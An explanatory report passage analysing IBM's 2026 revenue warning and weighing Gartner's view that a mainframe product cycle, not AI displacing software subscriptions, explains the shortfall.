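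IBM's fall could be evidence of the SaaSpocalypse in two ways. Customers might have replaced IBM's software with AI, or they might have spent their software money on AI hardware. The fear in February was mainly that customers would replace software with AI. Lichtenberg reports that Richard Waters of the Financial Times called IBM's fall a "warning to the IT sector". TLDR (2026), a technology newsletter, summarised an article with almost the same words in its headline, and the summary describes AI spending crowding out other purchases, which is the second possibility.

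A day after the fall, Gartner's *IBM's 2Q26 Preview Signals a Mainframe Cycle Reset* (2026) said the warning reflected the product cycle of mainframes and was not a sign of the SaaSpocalypse. Gartner had a stake, as its own shares fell 3.5 percent that afternoon because of IBM's warning, according to StockStory's *Gartner and DXC Shares Plummet, What You Need To Know* (2026). Gartner does see a threat from AI in general, having estimated earlier in July that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, put $234 billion of spending on business software at risk.

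Gartner is mostly right about IBM, although the mainframe cycle alone cannot explain why transaction processing software shrank. The SaaSpocalypse theory concerns subscriptions, but IBM's software shortfall came mostly from large licence agreements tied to mainframes. Customers signed some of the delayed contracts within weeks, which they would have been unlikely to do if AI had replaced the software.
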